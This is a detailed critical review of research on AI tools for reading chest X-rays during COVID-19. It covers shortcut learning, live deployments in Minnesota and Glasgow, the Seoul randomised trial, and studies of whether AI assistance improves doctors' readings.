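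Performance depended heavily on how ill the patients were. In Granada, the best model missed 33% of infected patients whose X-rays showed severe disease, 70% of those with moderate disease and about 94% of those with mild disease. It also missed 99% of infected patients whose X-rays looked normal to radiologists, which is understandable. The misses in mild disease are more damaging, because a flag could have helped doctors with those cases, whereas they are unlikely to need software to notice severe pneumonia.

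The models also made errors on other lung diseases. The best one misclassified 40% of the Leeds patients who had another kind of pneumonia. When Harkness and colleagues removed those patients, its AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.88 and the share of its COVID-19 flags that were correct rose from 34% to 98%. The second rise mostly reflects prevalence, because the published figures imply that nearly nine in ten of the remaining X-rays were positive. The AUC also varied with smoking history, from 0.79 for people who had never smoked to 0.73 for former smokers and 0.51, close to chance, for current smokers. Emergency departments treat smokers and patients with bacterial pneumonia, so the lower figures are the relevant ones there.

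### Whether cropping to the lungs helps

Harkness and colleagues retrained their three best models on X-rays cropped to a rectangle around the lungs, which removed corner markers the networks might be using. Overall accuracy did not improve. It was slightly worse in Leeds, while in Granada two of the three models did slightly better. After retraining on cropped images, the best model misclassified 51% of patients with other kinds of pneumonia, up from 40%.

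Harkness and colleagues think accuracy dropped slightly after cropping because the models lost some of their shortcuts. If so, the lower figure is more trustworthy. But breathing tubes, monitor wires and bone density remain visible in the cropped images, and the saliency maps still highlighted them.

In an experiment that Roberts and colleagues cite, researchers removed the lungs from chest X-rays and kept the rest of the image. A network could still identify which public collection an X-ray came from, with AUCs between 0.92 and almost 1, and could predict COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68. Any model trained on those collections should therefore score well above 0.68 before anyone concludes that it uses the lungs to detect COVID-19.

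Newer remedies change the training or the scores instead of the picture:

- *RoentMod* (2025) describes software that adds artificial findings to real X-rays, so that a network sees each finding without its usual companions. Training on these images made a network more accurate and less reliant on shortcuts. But it then tended to miss one finding when another was present, because the software had added only one at a time.
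- *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports good results from having a network imitate a more specialised one. The shortcuts in that test were artificial marks that the researchers had added themselves.
- *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) adjusts a network's scores separately for patients with and without chest drains, and reports large improvements over earlier methods.

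The researchers in the last two studies knew in advance which shortcut they were trying to counter, which a hospital in the first weeks of an epidemic would not know. A new network design is also unlikely to solve the problem by itself. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a comparison across four large X-ray collections in which no design was consistently reliable on images from new sources, and data quality mattered more than design.

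### The case for careful selection

In *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task Using Chest X-ray*, Zhang, Tie and colleagues (2022) set out to show that a model trained on better-chosen data would work on images from elsewhere. The team, based mainly at the University of Wisconsin, trained a model on 17,537 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, a group of five hospitals in Michigan. The infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals and the same months of 2020, so the model could not use the hospital or the date to tell them apart. The team used only X-rays taken within a week of a PCR test.

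They then tested the model on 15,097 other patients, using the same threshold everywhere:

| Test patients | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Ford, the following month | 0.82 | 51% | 94% |
| Valencia region, Spain | 0.81 | 52% | 91% |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.82 | 50% | 95% |
| A collection from several institutions | 0.79 | 45% | 92% |

The AUC hardly changes from row to row, even though the hospitals used different makes of X-ray machine. This is strong evidence that such models can work at new hospitals and that, contrary to common advice, their training data need not come from many hospitals. With only 100 training patients, the model's AUC was already between 0.70 and 0.73, so a hospital in a new epidemic could have a rough first version within weeks.

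A model can be consistent without being very useful. These figures mean that, at the University of Wisconsin, the model flagged about 350 of the 694 X-rays from infected patients, missed about as many, and raised about 270 false alarms. A doctor could not safely send a patient to an ordinary ward just because the model had not flagged their X-ray.

The true sensitivity was probably even lower. Before training and testing, Zhang and colleagues used another program to remove X-rays that showed no sign of pneumonia or other opacity, because they considered these uninformative about the disease. This is reasonable for training, but a hospital does not know in advance which infected patients have clear lungs. In one group of confirmed patients whose X-rays were reviewed by radiologists, three in ten did. If the same proportion applied here and the model missed them all, a sensitivity of 50% would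 fall to 35%. The filter also removed uninfected people with clear lungs, who are the easiest to classify correctly, so the model had the harder task of telling COVID-19 from other lung abnormalities. An AUC of about 0.8 is respectable for that task.

Stable accuracy does not rule out shortcuts like the one at hospital D. If infected patients in all four groups were more often too ill to stand, a model could have used the direction of the beam in every group. Zhang and colleagues measured their model's performance but did not examine which parts of the image it relied on.

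Still, their result fits well with the British one. Two teams that took care over their data, on different continents and with different networks, got AUCs of about 0.8 on patients from their own countries. The Cochrane averages for chest X-ray (a sensitivity and specificity of about 73% each) also correspond to an AUC of roughly 0.8, under standard statistical assumptions. An AUC of 0.8 may be close to the best anyone can do when detecting infection from a chest X-ray alone. If so, reviewers could have treated the early AUCs of 0.99 as a warning sign without testing the models.

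Zhang and colleagues do not recommend their model as a stand-alone test and think it would be more useful for setting the order of radiologists' reading lists. They also accept that only a prospective study, which runs the model on suspected patients before their PCR results are known, can show how well it would perform in practice. Tests on stored images can't show what happens when the patients, machines and virus change after a hospital starts using the software, and at least one COVID-19 model did lose accuracy in live use.

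## Live accuracy tests in Minnesota and Glasgow

One model, from the University of Minnesota, lost accuracy in live use. On 10 November 2020, the university and its hospital partner, M Health Fairview, connected it to the electronic patient records of 12 hospitals. *A Prospective Observational Study* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at every stage from public image collections to live patients, so its results show roughly where the model lost accuracy.

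The University of Minnesota said in a news release, *Researchers develop algorithm to analyze chest X-rays for COVID-19*, that the software would assess an X-ray within seconds and that staff could then see in the record that a patient probably had the virus. It also said that more than 450 health systems could get the software free through Epic, the company that makes the records system. Officially, the score was for investigational use.

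### How the tool scored an X-ray

Sun and colleagues trained the model on 2,220 X-rays from COVID-19 patients and 36,288 from other patients at their own hospitals, and added 9,592 public images. The local COVID-19 images dated from March to June 2020. The comparison images dated from October 2016 to the first days of March 2020, so almost all of them predated the local epidemic.

The software processed each new X-ray in three steps:

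- **Outlining the lungs.** A U-Net marked the lungs so that the next network would concentrate on them. The team hoped this would keep the model from learning shortcuts. The outline can leave out parts of the lung that lie behind the heart or diaphragm.
- **Rejecting odd images.** One check used a network that had learned to tell real X-rays from computer-made ones, and rejected any image that looked unlike the training set. The other rejected an image if the outlined lungs filled less than 10% or more than 90% of it. Together they removed about 10% of images, such as a side view that someone had filed as a frontal one, and left these for a person to look at.
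- **Classifying the rest.** A network that had first learned from everyday photographs, and then from the chest X-rays, gave each image a score from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of COVID-19.

Rejecting odd images is sensible, but it leaves about one patient in ten without a score. Some of these patients were probably too ill to hold still or sit straight for the X-ray.

### From 0.95 to 0.70

| Test | X-rays | Share from COVID-19 patients | AUC |
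|---|---|---|---|
| Public collections | Not stated | Not stated | Above 0.95 |
| Own hospitals, July 2020 | 7,005 | 25% | 0.80 |
| Indiana University | 10,002 | 30% | 0.76 |
| Emory University | 2,002 | 50% | 0.72 |
| Live, first week (November 2020) | 683 | 20% | 0.70 |
| Live, January to March 2021 | 5,335 | 4.8% | 0.70 |

The AUC does not depend on how common the disease is, so the falling share of COVID-19 patients does not explain why it fell. Sun and colleagues call the result on the public images unrealistic. Most of the public COVID-19 images came from Spain, while all the comparison images came from the United States. This difference encourages the shortcuts described in the previous section, and outlining the lungs evidently did not prevent them.

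At Indiana, one of the two outside health systems, the uninfected patients had their X-rays in 2019 and the infected patients had theirs in 2020, so changes in equipment or practice between the two years could have helped the model. At Emory, the other system, all the patients came from the same five months of 2020, and the AUC was lower. *AI falls short diagnosing COVID-19 in real-world trial* (Morton, 2022) reports that the final version of the study, published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2022, gave lower AUCs for both places, 0.72 for Indiana and 0.66 for Emory.

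The drop from 0.80 in July to 0.70 in November is more surprising, since these were the same hospitals only four months apart. The most likely reason is that the model scored different patients. The July test covered all adult chest X-rays, presumably including those of patients already in hospital with confirmed COVID-19. The live tool scored only patients whose COVID-19 status was unknown or negative. Patients in hospital with confirmed COVID-19 tend to be sicker, and their X-rays are easier to recognise. Sun and colleagues accept that their model might have done better if it had scored such patients too. But 0.70 is the figure that matters for triage, because doctors already suspect COVID-19 in patients who have tested positive.

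### What 0.70 means at the bedside

It is hard to tell from the published figures how often a flagged patient had COVID-19. For January to March, Sun and colleagues report a precision (positive predictive value) of 0.97 and a recall (sensitivity) of 0.45, but these figures do not seem to describe infected patients. If they did, the tool would have raised only about four false alarms among 5,077 uninfected people, and its AUC could hardly have been as low as 0.70. The precision also rose from 0.95 to 0.98 as COVID-19 became rarer over the period, whereas positive predictive value normally falls when a disease becomes rarer.

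Both oddities disappear if the figures describe the *uninfected* patients. In that case, 97% of unflagged patients were uninfected, and 45% of uninfected patients went unflagged. For 1,000 patients, that gives approximately:

| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 524 | 559 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 428 | 441 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

Before the X-ray, a patient's chance of having COVID-19 was 4.8%. It rose to about 6% if the AI flagged the image and fell to about 3% if it didn't. Few doctors would isolate a patient with a 6% chance but send one with a 3% chance to an open ward.

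A stricter threshold would have helped somewhat. Half of the infected patients and roughly a quarter of the uninfected scored 0.1 or more. A threshold of 0.1 would have produced about 24 correct flags and 238 false ones per 1,000 patients, so about 9% of flags would have been correct. This is a rough estimate because the paper rounds the scores to one decimal place. Sun and colleagues write that a high score was typically correct, which seems inconsistent with these numbers unless they meant only the very highest scores.

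The rule for choosing the threshold also encouraged false alarms. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2022) explain in *Chest Radiograph AI Diagnostic Tool for COVID-19 (M Health Fairview)*, a published summary of the model, that each institution picked the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The index gives equal weight to a percentage point of either. In the live group, one point of sensitivity was 2.6 infected patients and one point of specificity was 51 uninfected ones, so the rule allowed up to about 20 false alarms to catch one more infection. That tradeoff may be good if a false alarm leads only to a swab, but it is bad if a false alarm takes up an isolation room.

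Sun and colleagues defend the modest AUC by comparing it with that of the white blood cell count, which has an AUC of 0.70 to 0.75 for appendicitis and which doctors still find useful. The comparison is only partly fair. Doctors use the blood count in patients who already have a tender abdomen, so appendicitis is fairly likely and even weak evidence can change a decision. The Minnesota software, by contrast, scored emergency patients and inpatients whether or not anyone suspected COVID-19. The study also did not test whether the score added anything to a patient's symptoms, oxygen level and history of exposure, though the team proposed including such information in a later model.

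### The radiologists did only slightly better

For the 2022 version, two radiologists independently read a separate set of 1,638 images. They classified 67.8% and 68.6% correctly, compared with 63.5% for the software. With this many images, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. These percentages are a poor guide to accuracy in live use, where a reader who called every X-ray negative would have been right 95% of the time.

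The software did worse than two experienced radiologists, but they still got almost a third of the images wrong. The team suspected that "it may be impossible" to separate COVID-19 from other conditions using X-ray findings alone, according to Applied Radiology's *AI Diagnostic Tool Underperforms in Detecting COVID-19 on Chest Radiographs*. A smaller comparison, *COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest Radiograph Using Artificial Intelligence*, is consistent with this, reporting an AUC of 0.68 for its software and 0.67 for its radiologists. Singapore's tool did much better in live use, but it had the easier task of finding visible pneumonia.

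The Minnesota scores by severity fit this explanation. The median score was 0.0 for uninfected patients, 0.1 for those with mild or moderate COVID-19 and 0.2 for those who eventually needed intensive care. The software separated severe cases from uninfected patients better than it separated mild ones. But half of the patients who ended up in intensive care had a first score of 0.2 or less on a scale up to 1.

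### Differences between groups

Sun and colleagues checked whether the model worked equally well for different patients, which few developers of COVID-19 imaging models had done. These are the AUCs:

| Patients | Emory | Live in Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Women | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| White | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Black | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Asian | Counted under "other" | 0.94 |
| Other | 0.78 | 0.82 |

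The very high figure of 0.94 is based on only about 19 infected Asian patients. The gap between men and women is more convincing because it was the same size in both places. In the 2022 version, the software missed infected women more often (lower sensitivity) and wrongly flagged uninfected men more often (lower specificity). One would expect this if men tended to get higher scores and the same threshold was used for everyone.

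Sun and colleagues suggest that the model worked better for men and patients from ethnic minorities because their disease was more severe on average. The results by severity make this plausible, and comparing equally ill patients could test it. They conclude that the model "does perform equitably" and is unlikely to widen existing disparities. The claim about disparities is reasonable, since the model did not do worse for minority patients. Saying that it performs equitably is generous, because it beat guessing by only 0.15 in White patients, who made up about two-thirds of the infected group.

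### Nineteen weeks without drift

Sun and colleagues checked for drift, a loss of accuracy after a model goes into use, by dividing the 5,335 live X-rays into four consecutive groups of about 1,334. The AUCs were 0.69, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74, and the team reports no significant drift over 19 weeks.

The check could have missed a moderate change because each group had only about 47 to 95 infected patients. The last AUC could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.65 to 0.83. The team spent eight weeks teaching staff about the tool and reports accuracy only for the first week and weeks 8 to 19.

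The share of flags that are correct can also change a lot while the AUC stays stable. COVID-19 patients made up 20.4% of the group in the first live week and 3.5% in the last quarter. If sensitivity and specificity stayed at the levels in the table of 1,000 patients, about one flag in four was correct in November and about one in twenty by February and March. A hospital therefore needs to track the share of correct flags as well as the AUC, and this is easy once the test results are in.

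### A higher score in Glasgow

*Development and prospective validation of COVID-19 chest X-ray screening model* (Drozdov, Szubert and colleagues, 2021) reports a considerably better result for CovIx, a tool from the London company Bering and the health board NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde. The team first trained CovIx on 284,904 X-rays from before 2020, using a language model to extract findings such as consolidation from the radiologists' reports. They then trained it on 8,239 X-rays of patients with suspected COVID-19 from March to May 2020, 1,650 of them positive. CovIx averages the outputs of three networks, each of which classifies the X-ray as normal, COVID-19, another pneumonia or another abnormality. Two of the networks analyse the whole X-ray at different levels of detail, and the third analyses 50 small patches of lung.

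The test set was 3,289 X-rays taken between June and September 2020 at four emergency sites, 249 of them (7.6%) from COVID-19 patients. The AUC was 0.86. Sensitivity was 55% and positive predictive value 40%, so CovIx found about 140 of the infected patients, missed about 110 and wrongly flagged more than 200 others. The paper's abstract gives a sensitivity of "up to 0.83", but that figure applies only to patients aged 49 to 60.

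In Glasgow, two in five of CovIx's flags were correct, compared with perhaps one in sixteen flags in Minnesota. Prevalence explains little of this difference, because CovIx's positive predictive value would still be nearly 30% if only 4.8% of patients were infected. But nearly 4% of the patients it did not flag had COVID-19, so staff could not have relied on it to rule out infection.

Drozdov and colleagues also report that CovIx performed about as well as four radiologists on 100 consecutive X-rays from June, 17 of them from COVID-19 patients. CovIx found 14 of the 17, while the radiologists each found between 6 and 12. This comparison makes CovIx look better than it is. If CovIx finds 55% of cases overall, it would find 14 or more out of 17 only about one time in fifty, so either the result was lucky or the June cases were easier to detect than the rest. The radiologists were also fairly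 junior, with an average of two and a half years since their specialist examination.

Across all four classes, CovIx was right on 60% of the images and the radiologists' consensus on 66%, a difference that could be due to chance. CovIx found all eight cases of non-COVID pneumonia, but it also gave that label to about 27 patients who did not have it. An emergency doctor who followed CovIx would have given a lot of unnecessary antibiotics. For this class, CovIx had an accuracy of 73%, against 88% for the consensus, although the paper also claims a significant improvement over the radiologists.

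### Why the two results differ

The gap between CovIx's AUC of 0.86 and the Minnesota tool's 0.70 exaggerates the difference between the tools. Drozdov and colleagues call their test of CovIx prospective because the patients came after the training period, but they ran it on de-identified images in a research environment. The closest equivalent is Minnesota's July test, which had an AUC of 0.80. The Minnesota tool's AUC fell to 0.70 when it went live, and no one knows how much CovIx's would have fallen in live use.

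Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the training data. CovIx learned to tell infected from uninfected patients among people whom doctors suspected of having COVID-19 in the same hospitals and months, and it had to do the same in the test. Minnesota's model learned to tell patients seen during the epidemic from patients seen in earlier years, but it then had to pick out infected people among patients who had all come during the epidemic.

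The images and labels may have helped CovIx as well:

- Only 38% of the Glasgow pandemic images passed the team's selection, which excluded low-resolution images, follow-up X-rays and images whose view was uncertain. A live tool has to cope with many of these.
- Glasgow counted a patient as positive if a PCR test was positive within 14 days of the X-ray. Minnesota allowed four weeks, long enough to include people who caught the virus after their X-ray.
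- Glasgow also accepted a diagnosis code for COVID-19 without a positive test. A doctor might have based that diagnosis partly on the X-ray, which would make the software look more accurate than it was.

CovIx also had the advantage of being tested in its developers' own health board. Drozdov and colleagues tried two other teams' models on the Glasgow patients. COVID-Net labelled 98% of the images as COVID-19 and had an AUC of 0.54. DeepCOVID-XR, which had scored 0.90 on an independent test set elsewhere, got 0.65. The patients in that earlier test were probably sicker, since 97% of the images were front views, compared with 28% in Glasgow. These results suggest that Glasgow's patients were not unusually easy to classify. They also show that a model that did well elsewhere can perform much worse in a new city, and Drozdov and colleagues did not test CovIx outside their own health board.

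When the team ran CovIx on 5,000 emergency X-rays from before the pandemic, it flagged only 156, or 3%. But radiologists had reported 51% of the flagged images as normal, close to the 56% in the whole set, so these flags seem to have had little to do with anything a radiologist could see. That is some reason for caution. CovIx's errors on the pandemic patients were easier to explain. Most of the false alarms were on X-rays with a real abnormality, such as fluid around the lungs, and only 23 of the 105 COVID-19 patients it missed had typical signs of the disease. Like the Minnesota tool, CovIx was better at finding COVID-19 in men, perhaps because their disease was more severe or because breast tissue can look like a hazy patch of lung.

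Neither study measured whether patients did better. The Glasgow team only looked back at images, so CovIx could not have affected anyone's care. In Minnesota, doctors could see the score during the patient's visit, but the study did not report whether they looked at it, ordered more tests or isolated anyone sooner. If they did test more readily after a high score, they would have found a larger share of the infections among high-scoring patients than among the rest. That would have made the tool look more accurate than it was, so the live AUC of 0.70 might be slightly too high.

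## The Seoul randomised trial of AI help for emergency X-ray readers

The Minnesota and Glasgow studies mostly tested software by itself. Hwang, Goo and colleagues (2023) tested whether doctors read X-rays better with its help, using a randomised controlled trial in the emergency department of Seoul National University Hospital, reported in *Conventional Versus Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*.

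Rhee, Hong and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Chest Radiographs for Predicting Major Adverse Events* that the 3,576 patients came between June 2020 and December 2021, so the whole trial took place during the pandemic. The trial counted any acute chest disease, not only COVID-19, but its patients had the complaints that brought people with COVID-19 to hospital, such as fever, cough and breathlessness. The trial's registry entry, copied on MedPath as *Sensitivity of chest X-ray in patients with suspected acute thoracic diseases*, shows that the team left out injured patients and those in the most urgent triage category, so the results offer little evidence about patients who arrived close to death.

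Trainee radiologists on duty read the X-rays. In the AI group, they had Lunit INSIGHT CXR, commercial software that colours suspicious areas of an X-ray and gives the likelihood of an abnormality as a percentage. The rest of the patients' care followed the hospital's usual practice.

Hwang and colleagues determined who had really been ill by reviewing each patient's medical record at least 30 days after the visit, when further tests and the course of the illness had usually settled the diagnosis. This is a better standard than the one used in Singapore, a second radiologist's opinion of the same image. It is also harder for readers to meet, because some conditions, such as a blood clot in the lungs, often leave no clear sign on an X-ray.

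### No measurable difference

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,761 | 1,815 |
| Had an acute chest disease | 472 | 491 |
| Reader found it (sensitivity) | 317 (67.2%) | 324 (66.0%) |
| Had no acute chest disease | 1,289 | 1,324 |
| Reader wrongly reported one | 249 (19.3%) | 245 (18.5%) |

The trainees missed about a third of the ill patients and raised a false alarm for almost a fifth of the others, with or without the software.

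Hwang and colleagues express the comparison as an odds ratio, where 1 means that the software made no difference. For sensitivity, the odds are the number of ill patients found divided by the number missed. The ratio was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.70 to 1.49. If trainees find 66% of ill patients without AI, that interval corresponds to finding about 58% to 74% with it. For false alarms, the interval ran from 0.79 to 1.26, which corresponds to a rate of about 15% to 22% among patients who were not ill.

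So the trial does not rule out a moderate benefit. About 27% of the patients were ill, so the software could have led to anywhere from about 22 more correct detections per 1,000 patients to 22 fewer. Judging by the width of the interval, a trial like this would reliably detect only an improvement of about 11 percentage points. The registered target was 4,862 patients, and Hwang and colleagues randomised about three-quarters of that number. More patients would have narrowed the range, though probably not enough to show whether the software produces an improvement of, say, three points.

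"No benefit" is therefore a little too strong as a summary. "No large benefit for trainee radiologists" is safe.

### The software's own accuracy, and the patients' care

The trial found almost no benefit from using AI in live work, although an earlier study in the same city had given good reason to expect more. Ridley reports in *AI may help improve sensitivity of ED chest x-ray reads* that Hwang's team had run a commercial algorithm on more than 1,000 stored X-rays from its own emergency department. The algorithm had an AUC of 0.95, and radiology trainees' sensitivity improved when they used its results.

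Rhee and colleagues later ran a newer version of the Lunit software on the X-rays of all 3,576 trial patients, without any reader. They tested how well its score predicted a bad outcome, which they defined as admission, a return visit or death in the emergency department because of acute heart or lung disease. About a third of the patients had one. The AUC was 0.795 for the software and 0.610 for the triage level assigned on arrival. Adding the triage level to the software's score raised the AUC only to 0.799.

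The comparison favours the software, so it is weaker evidence for AI triage than it looks. Staff assign the triage level before anyone has taken an X-ray, and they use it to judge urgency of every kind. The trial also excluded patients in the top triage category, whose outcomes the scale would have predicted most easily. As with the severity scores, the outcome depended partly on doctors who had seen the image. A fairer comparison would have been with an emergency doctor who had examined the patient and seen the image.

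The trial also planned to measure several things that matter more to patients than a reader's sensitivity: time to the report, time to antibiotics, the number of CT scans, length of stay in the department and return visits within a month. The headline results cover only accuracy. A large improvement in length of stay or time to antibiotics seems unlikely, because the team would surely have put a clear benefit first, but this is only an inference. The software's effect on care is much less certain than its effect on reading.

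### Tests in which the software did help

Studies of the same kind of software outside live practice have often found gains. In *Effect of deep learning-based assistive technology use on chest radiograph interpretation*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2021) tested seven emergency doctors at another Korean hospital, also with Lunit's software. The doctors read the X-rays of 388 past patients, first alone and then immediately afterwards with the software's output. Their sensitivity rose from 62.0% to 68.9% and specificity from 88.3% to 91.4%.

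The Seoul trial's confidence interval includes a gain of seven points, so the trial did not refute this result. The two studies may even be consistent with each other, with the true benefit somewhere between zero and seven points.

Some or all of the gain Kim and colleagues found may have come from looking twice. Every doctor saw the AI output on a second look at the same image, and no comparison group took a second look without it. The software had little influence on where the doctors chose to send patients. They changed 126 of about 2,700 decisions, or fewer than one in twenty. That is far below the share in San Diego, where doctors said in one in five responses that the heat map had played some part in a decision. Kim and colleagues measured how consistent the decisions were, but not whether the changed ones were better.

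Doctors with no radiology training gain the most from AI help. In *Nonradiology Health Care Professionals Significantly Benefit From AI Assistance*, Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2024) had three trainee radiologists and three trainees in other specialties read 563 X-rays from Munich emergency units, first without AI and then with it about 12 months later. The non-radiologists' combined sensitivity for a collapsed lung rose from 71% to 93%, with no change in specificity. The trainee radiologists' sensitivity rose from 98% to 99%, and most of their gains on other findings were too small to distinguish from chance.

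The readers in Seoul were also trainee radiologists, so the Munich test and the Seoul trial provide much the same evidence on this point. The trial did not assess whether the software helps emergency doctors who read X-rays alone overnight, the intended users of San Diego's tool.

The Munich figures are probably too favourable. Rudolph and colleagues treated the answers that three senior radiologists gave with AI support as correct. If the software led the seniors and the trainees to the same wrong finding, the researchers counted it as right. The "combined" reader's score was also the sum of three people's scores, and few emergency departments have three doctors reading each X-ray. Some of the researchers worked for Siemens Healthcare.

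A much larger simulation from Macquarie University in Sydney found smaller effects. The Medical Republic's *AI boosts emergency doctors’ accuracy on chest x-rays* (2025) reports that 200 emergency doctors each worked through 18 written cases with and without software from the company Harrison.ai. Diagnostic accuracy improved by 5.9% and patient management decisions by 3.2%, so the improvement in management was about half that in diagnosis. A company officer called the evidence independent, but the study's funder says its partnership with Harrison.ai supported the tool's development.

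One randomised trial in live use did find a benefit. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that readers at a health screening centre in Seoul found more lung nodules when they used AI, which was again Lunit's software. AI help suits this task because a nodule in a healthy-looking person is small and easy to overlook, and the reader has no symptoms to go on. A feverish, breathless patient in an emergency department gives the reader far more reason to suspect a problem.

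### Why gains may shrink at work

The mix of cases is one likely reason. Two-thirds of Kim's X-rays were abnormal, because the team used patients whose doctors had also ordered a CT scan. In Munich, a radiologist picked the images so that each of the four findings appeared in roughly 10% to 20% of them. Someone who sees disease on every second film learns to expect it and may accept an AI flag more readily than on a shift when most films are clear. Even if Kim's readers kept their full seven-point gain in an ordinary department, they would have fewer ill patients to find. That gain would mean about 46 more detections per 1,000 X-rays with Kim's mix and about 19 with the mix in the Seoul trial.

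Missing clinical information can also exaggerate the benefit of AI help. The Munich readers saw only the image, so the software was their only other help. In practice, a doctor also knows the patient's fever, oxygen level and blood test results, which may already point to pneumonia. This can't explain Kim's result, because those doctors saw vital signs and laboratory values.

People also behave differently when they know someone is marking their answers. Kim's doctors sat in a separate room with a researcher, had no time limit, and had to answer again once the AI result was on screen. On a busy shift, a trainee can glance at the heat map or skip it. Hwang and colleagues wanted to measure the software's effect under ordinary conditions, where doctors can ignore it. The display may also matter. In *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection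 System*, five trainee radiologists' sensitivity on emergency X-rays varied with how the software showed its findings.

Perhaps the hardest problem is knowing when to trust the software. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, compared commercial software with one emergency doctor on the X-rays of 920 patients in Türkiye, using CT as the standard. The software and the doctor often missed different abnormalities. The software found 91% of the collapsed lungs and the doctor 51%. If a hospital accepted every abnormality reported by either, its detection rate would be 19 to 48 percentage points higher than the doctor's alone, depending on the type of abnormality.

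Counting an image as positive when either reader flags it also accepts every false alarm from either reader, and specificity fell. To get the apparently large benefit without the extra false alarms, the doctor would have to tell the software's correct flags from its false ones on images where the doctor saw nothing. The study did not test whether doctors can do this, because the doctor never saw the software's output.

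The software also had less potential to help with COVID-19 than with some other conditions. It was clearly more sensitive than the doctor for collapsed lungs, nodules and broken ribs, but for consolidation and hazy opacities, the signs of pneumonia, the difference could have been due to chance.

More detections also affect the rest of the hospital. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, ran an online simulation with emergency doctors and concluded that AI alerts changed which patients got CT scans but did not reduce the number of scans. Extra scans are a particular problem in a pandemic, when scanner time is short.

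### Who benefits

If the average gain is small, a hospital might still give the software to the doctors who would gain most, but it is unclear whether those are the beginners. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, a systematic review, found that less experienced readers benefited more in some studies and more experienced readers did in others. In Kim's simulation, doctors with under two years' experience and their seniors both gained about seven percentage points of sensitivity, although the beginners changed their decisions more often.

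Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tested AI assistance with 140 radiologists and X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists gave a probability for each of 15 findings, and the team measured how far it was from the correct value on a scale of 0 to 100. With AI, the average error fell by 0.47 points among the half of radiologists who gained most and rose by 0.36 points among the other half. These effects nearly cancel out, much as in the Seoul trial.

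Years of experience, training in chest radiology and previous use of AI did not predict which half a radiologist would be in. Neither did skill without the software, which is surprising because weaker readers have more room to improve.

Yu and colleagues show how easily a study can wrongly conclude that software helps weaker radiologists more. Suppose two radiologists each usually classify 15 out of 20 X-rays correctly. On the day of the test, one is unlucky and gets 12, while the other is lucky and gets 18. Both then read the films again with useless software and score their usual 15. The software appears to have helped the "weak" radiologist by three X-rays and harmed the "strong" one by three. Yu and colleagues found a highly significant pattern of this kind when they measured skill and benefit on the same patients, but it disappeared when they measured them on different patients.

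The quality of the software's advice mattered more than who was reading the X-ray. Radiologists benefited more when its prediction was close to the truth, and inaccurate predictions made their readings worse. Other researchers have tested this effect by giving doctors deliberately wrong advice.

All of Yu's readers were radiologists, so the study doesn't contradict the finding from Munich that doctors in other specialties gain more. The statistical trap doesn't explain that finding either, since Rudolph and colleagues grouped their readers by profession, not by score. It is still unclear whether AI help would benefit a hospital without radiologists on site. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes a planned trial of AI help for general practitioners, but its main outcome is again the accuracy of the reading.

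### Faster, with no gain in accuracy

The Seoul trial began in 2020, and software has improved since, so current products might do better. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports a 2026 study from the Technical University of Munich. Lemke and colleagues tested four commercial tools with five radiologists who had one to six years' experience. Each radiologist read the X-rays of 1,200 patients five times, once unaided and once with each tool, at least two weeks apart.

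None of the tools consistently made the radiologists more accurate. For fluid around the lungs and for nodules, some radiologists did worse with some tools because they reported more findings that weren't there. This was a reading test, like Kim's and Rudolph's, but Lemke and colleagues used consecutive patients instead of picking interesting ones. The lack of a consistent gain here supports the suspicion that selecting cases produced part of the gain in other studies.

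Three of the five radiologists read faster, by 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident. Greater confidence with no change in accuracy is a doubtful benefit, because a confident reader is less likely to ask a colleague. With some of the tools, the radiologists did ask for senior advice less often.

Newer software writes the report itself. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department*, Huang, Neill and colleagues (2023) had six emergency doctors rate reports on 500 X-rays without knowing whether AI or a radiologist had written them. The doctors rated the AI's reports about as highly as those of the hospital's radiologists and higher than those of the remote radiologists who covered the nights. Yet the AI detected 84.8% of the abnormal X-rays, while the remote radiologists detected 91.5%. Part of that gap may be bias, because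 the hospital radiologists who set the standard had seen the remote radiologists' reports first. The doctors seem to have given higher ratings to reports with fuller, tidier prose.

The same group then put AI drafts into routine use across 12 hospitals from November 2023 to April 2024. The software produced a draft about three seconds after receiving the image, and the radiologist corrected and signed it. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays reported this way, mostly of the chest, with the same number reported by the same radiologists before they had the drafts. The average reporting time fell from 189 seconds to 160. Colleagues who reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts found no difference in accuracy.

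This is better evidence than most before-and-after comparisons, because radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no change in speed over the same period. But it was not a randomised trial. Radiologists had to select the draft template, and if they tended to choose it for simple X-rays, some of the time saved would be due to the X-rays rather than the drafts. The true saving could also be anywhere from 8 to 51 seconds per X-ray. At the average of 29 seconds, a radiologist who reports 200 X-rays a day would save more than an hour and a half, which adds capacity in a way that changing the reading order does not.

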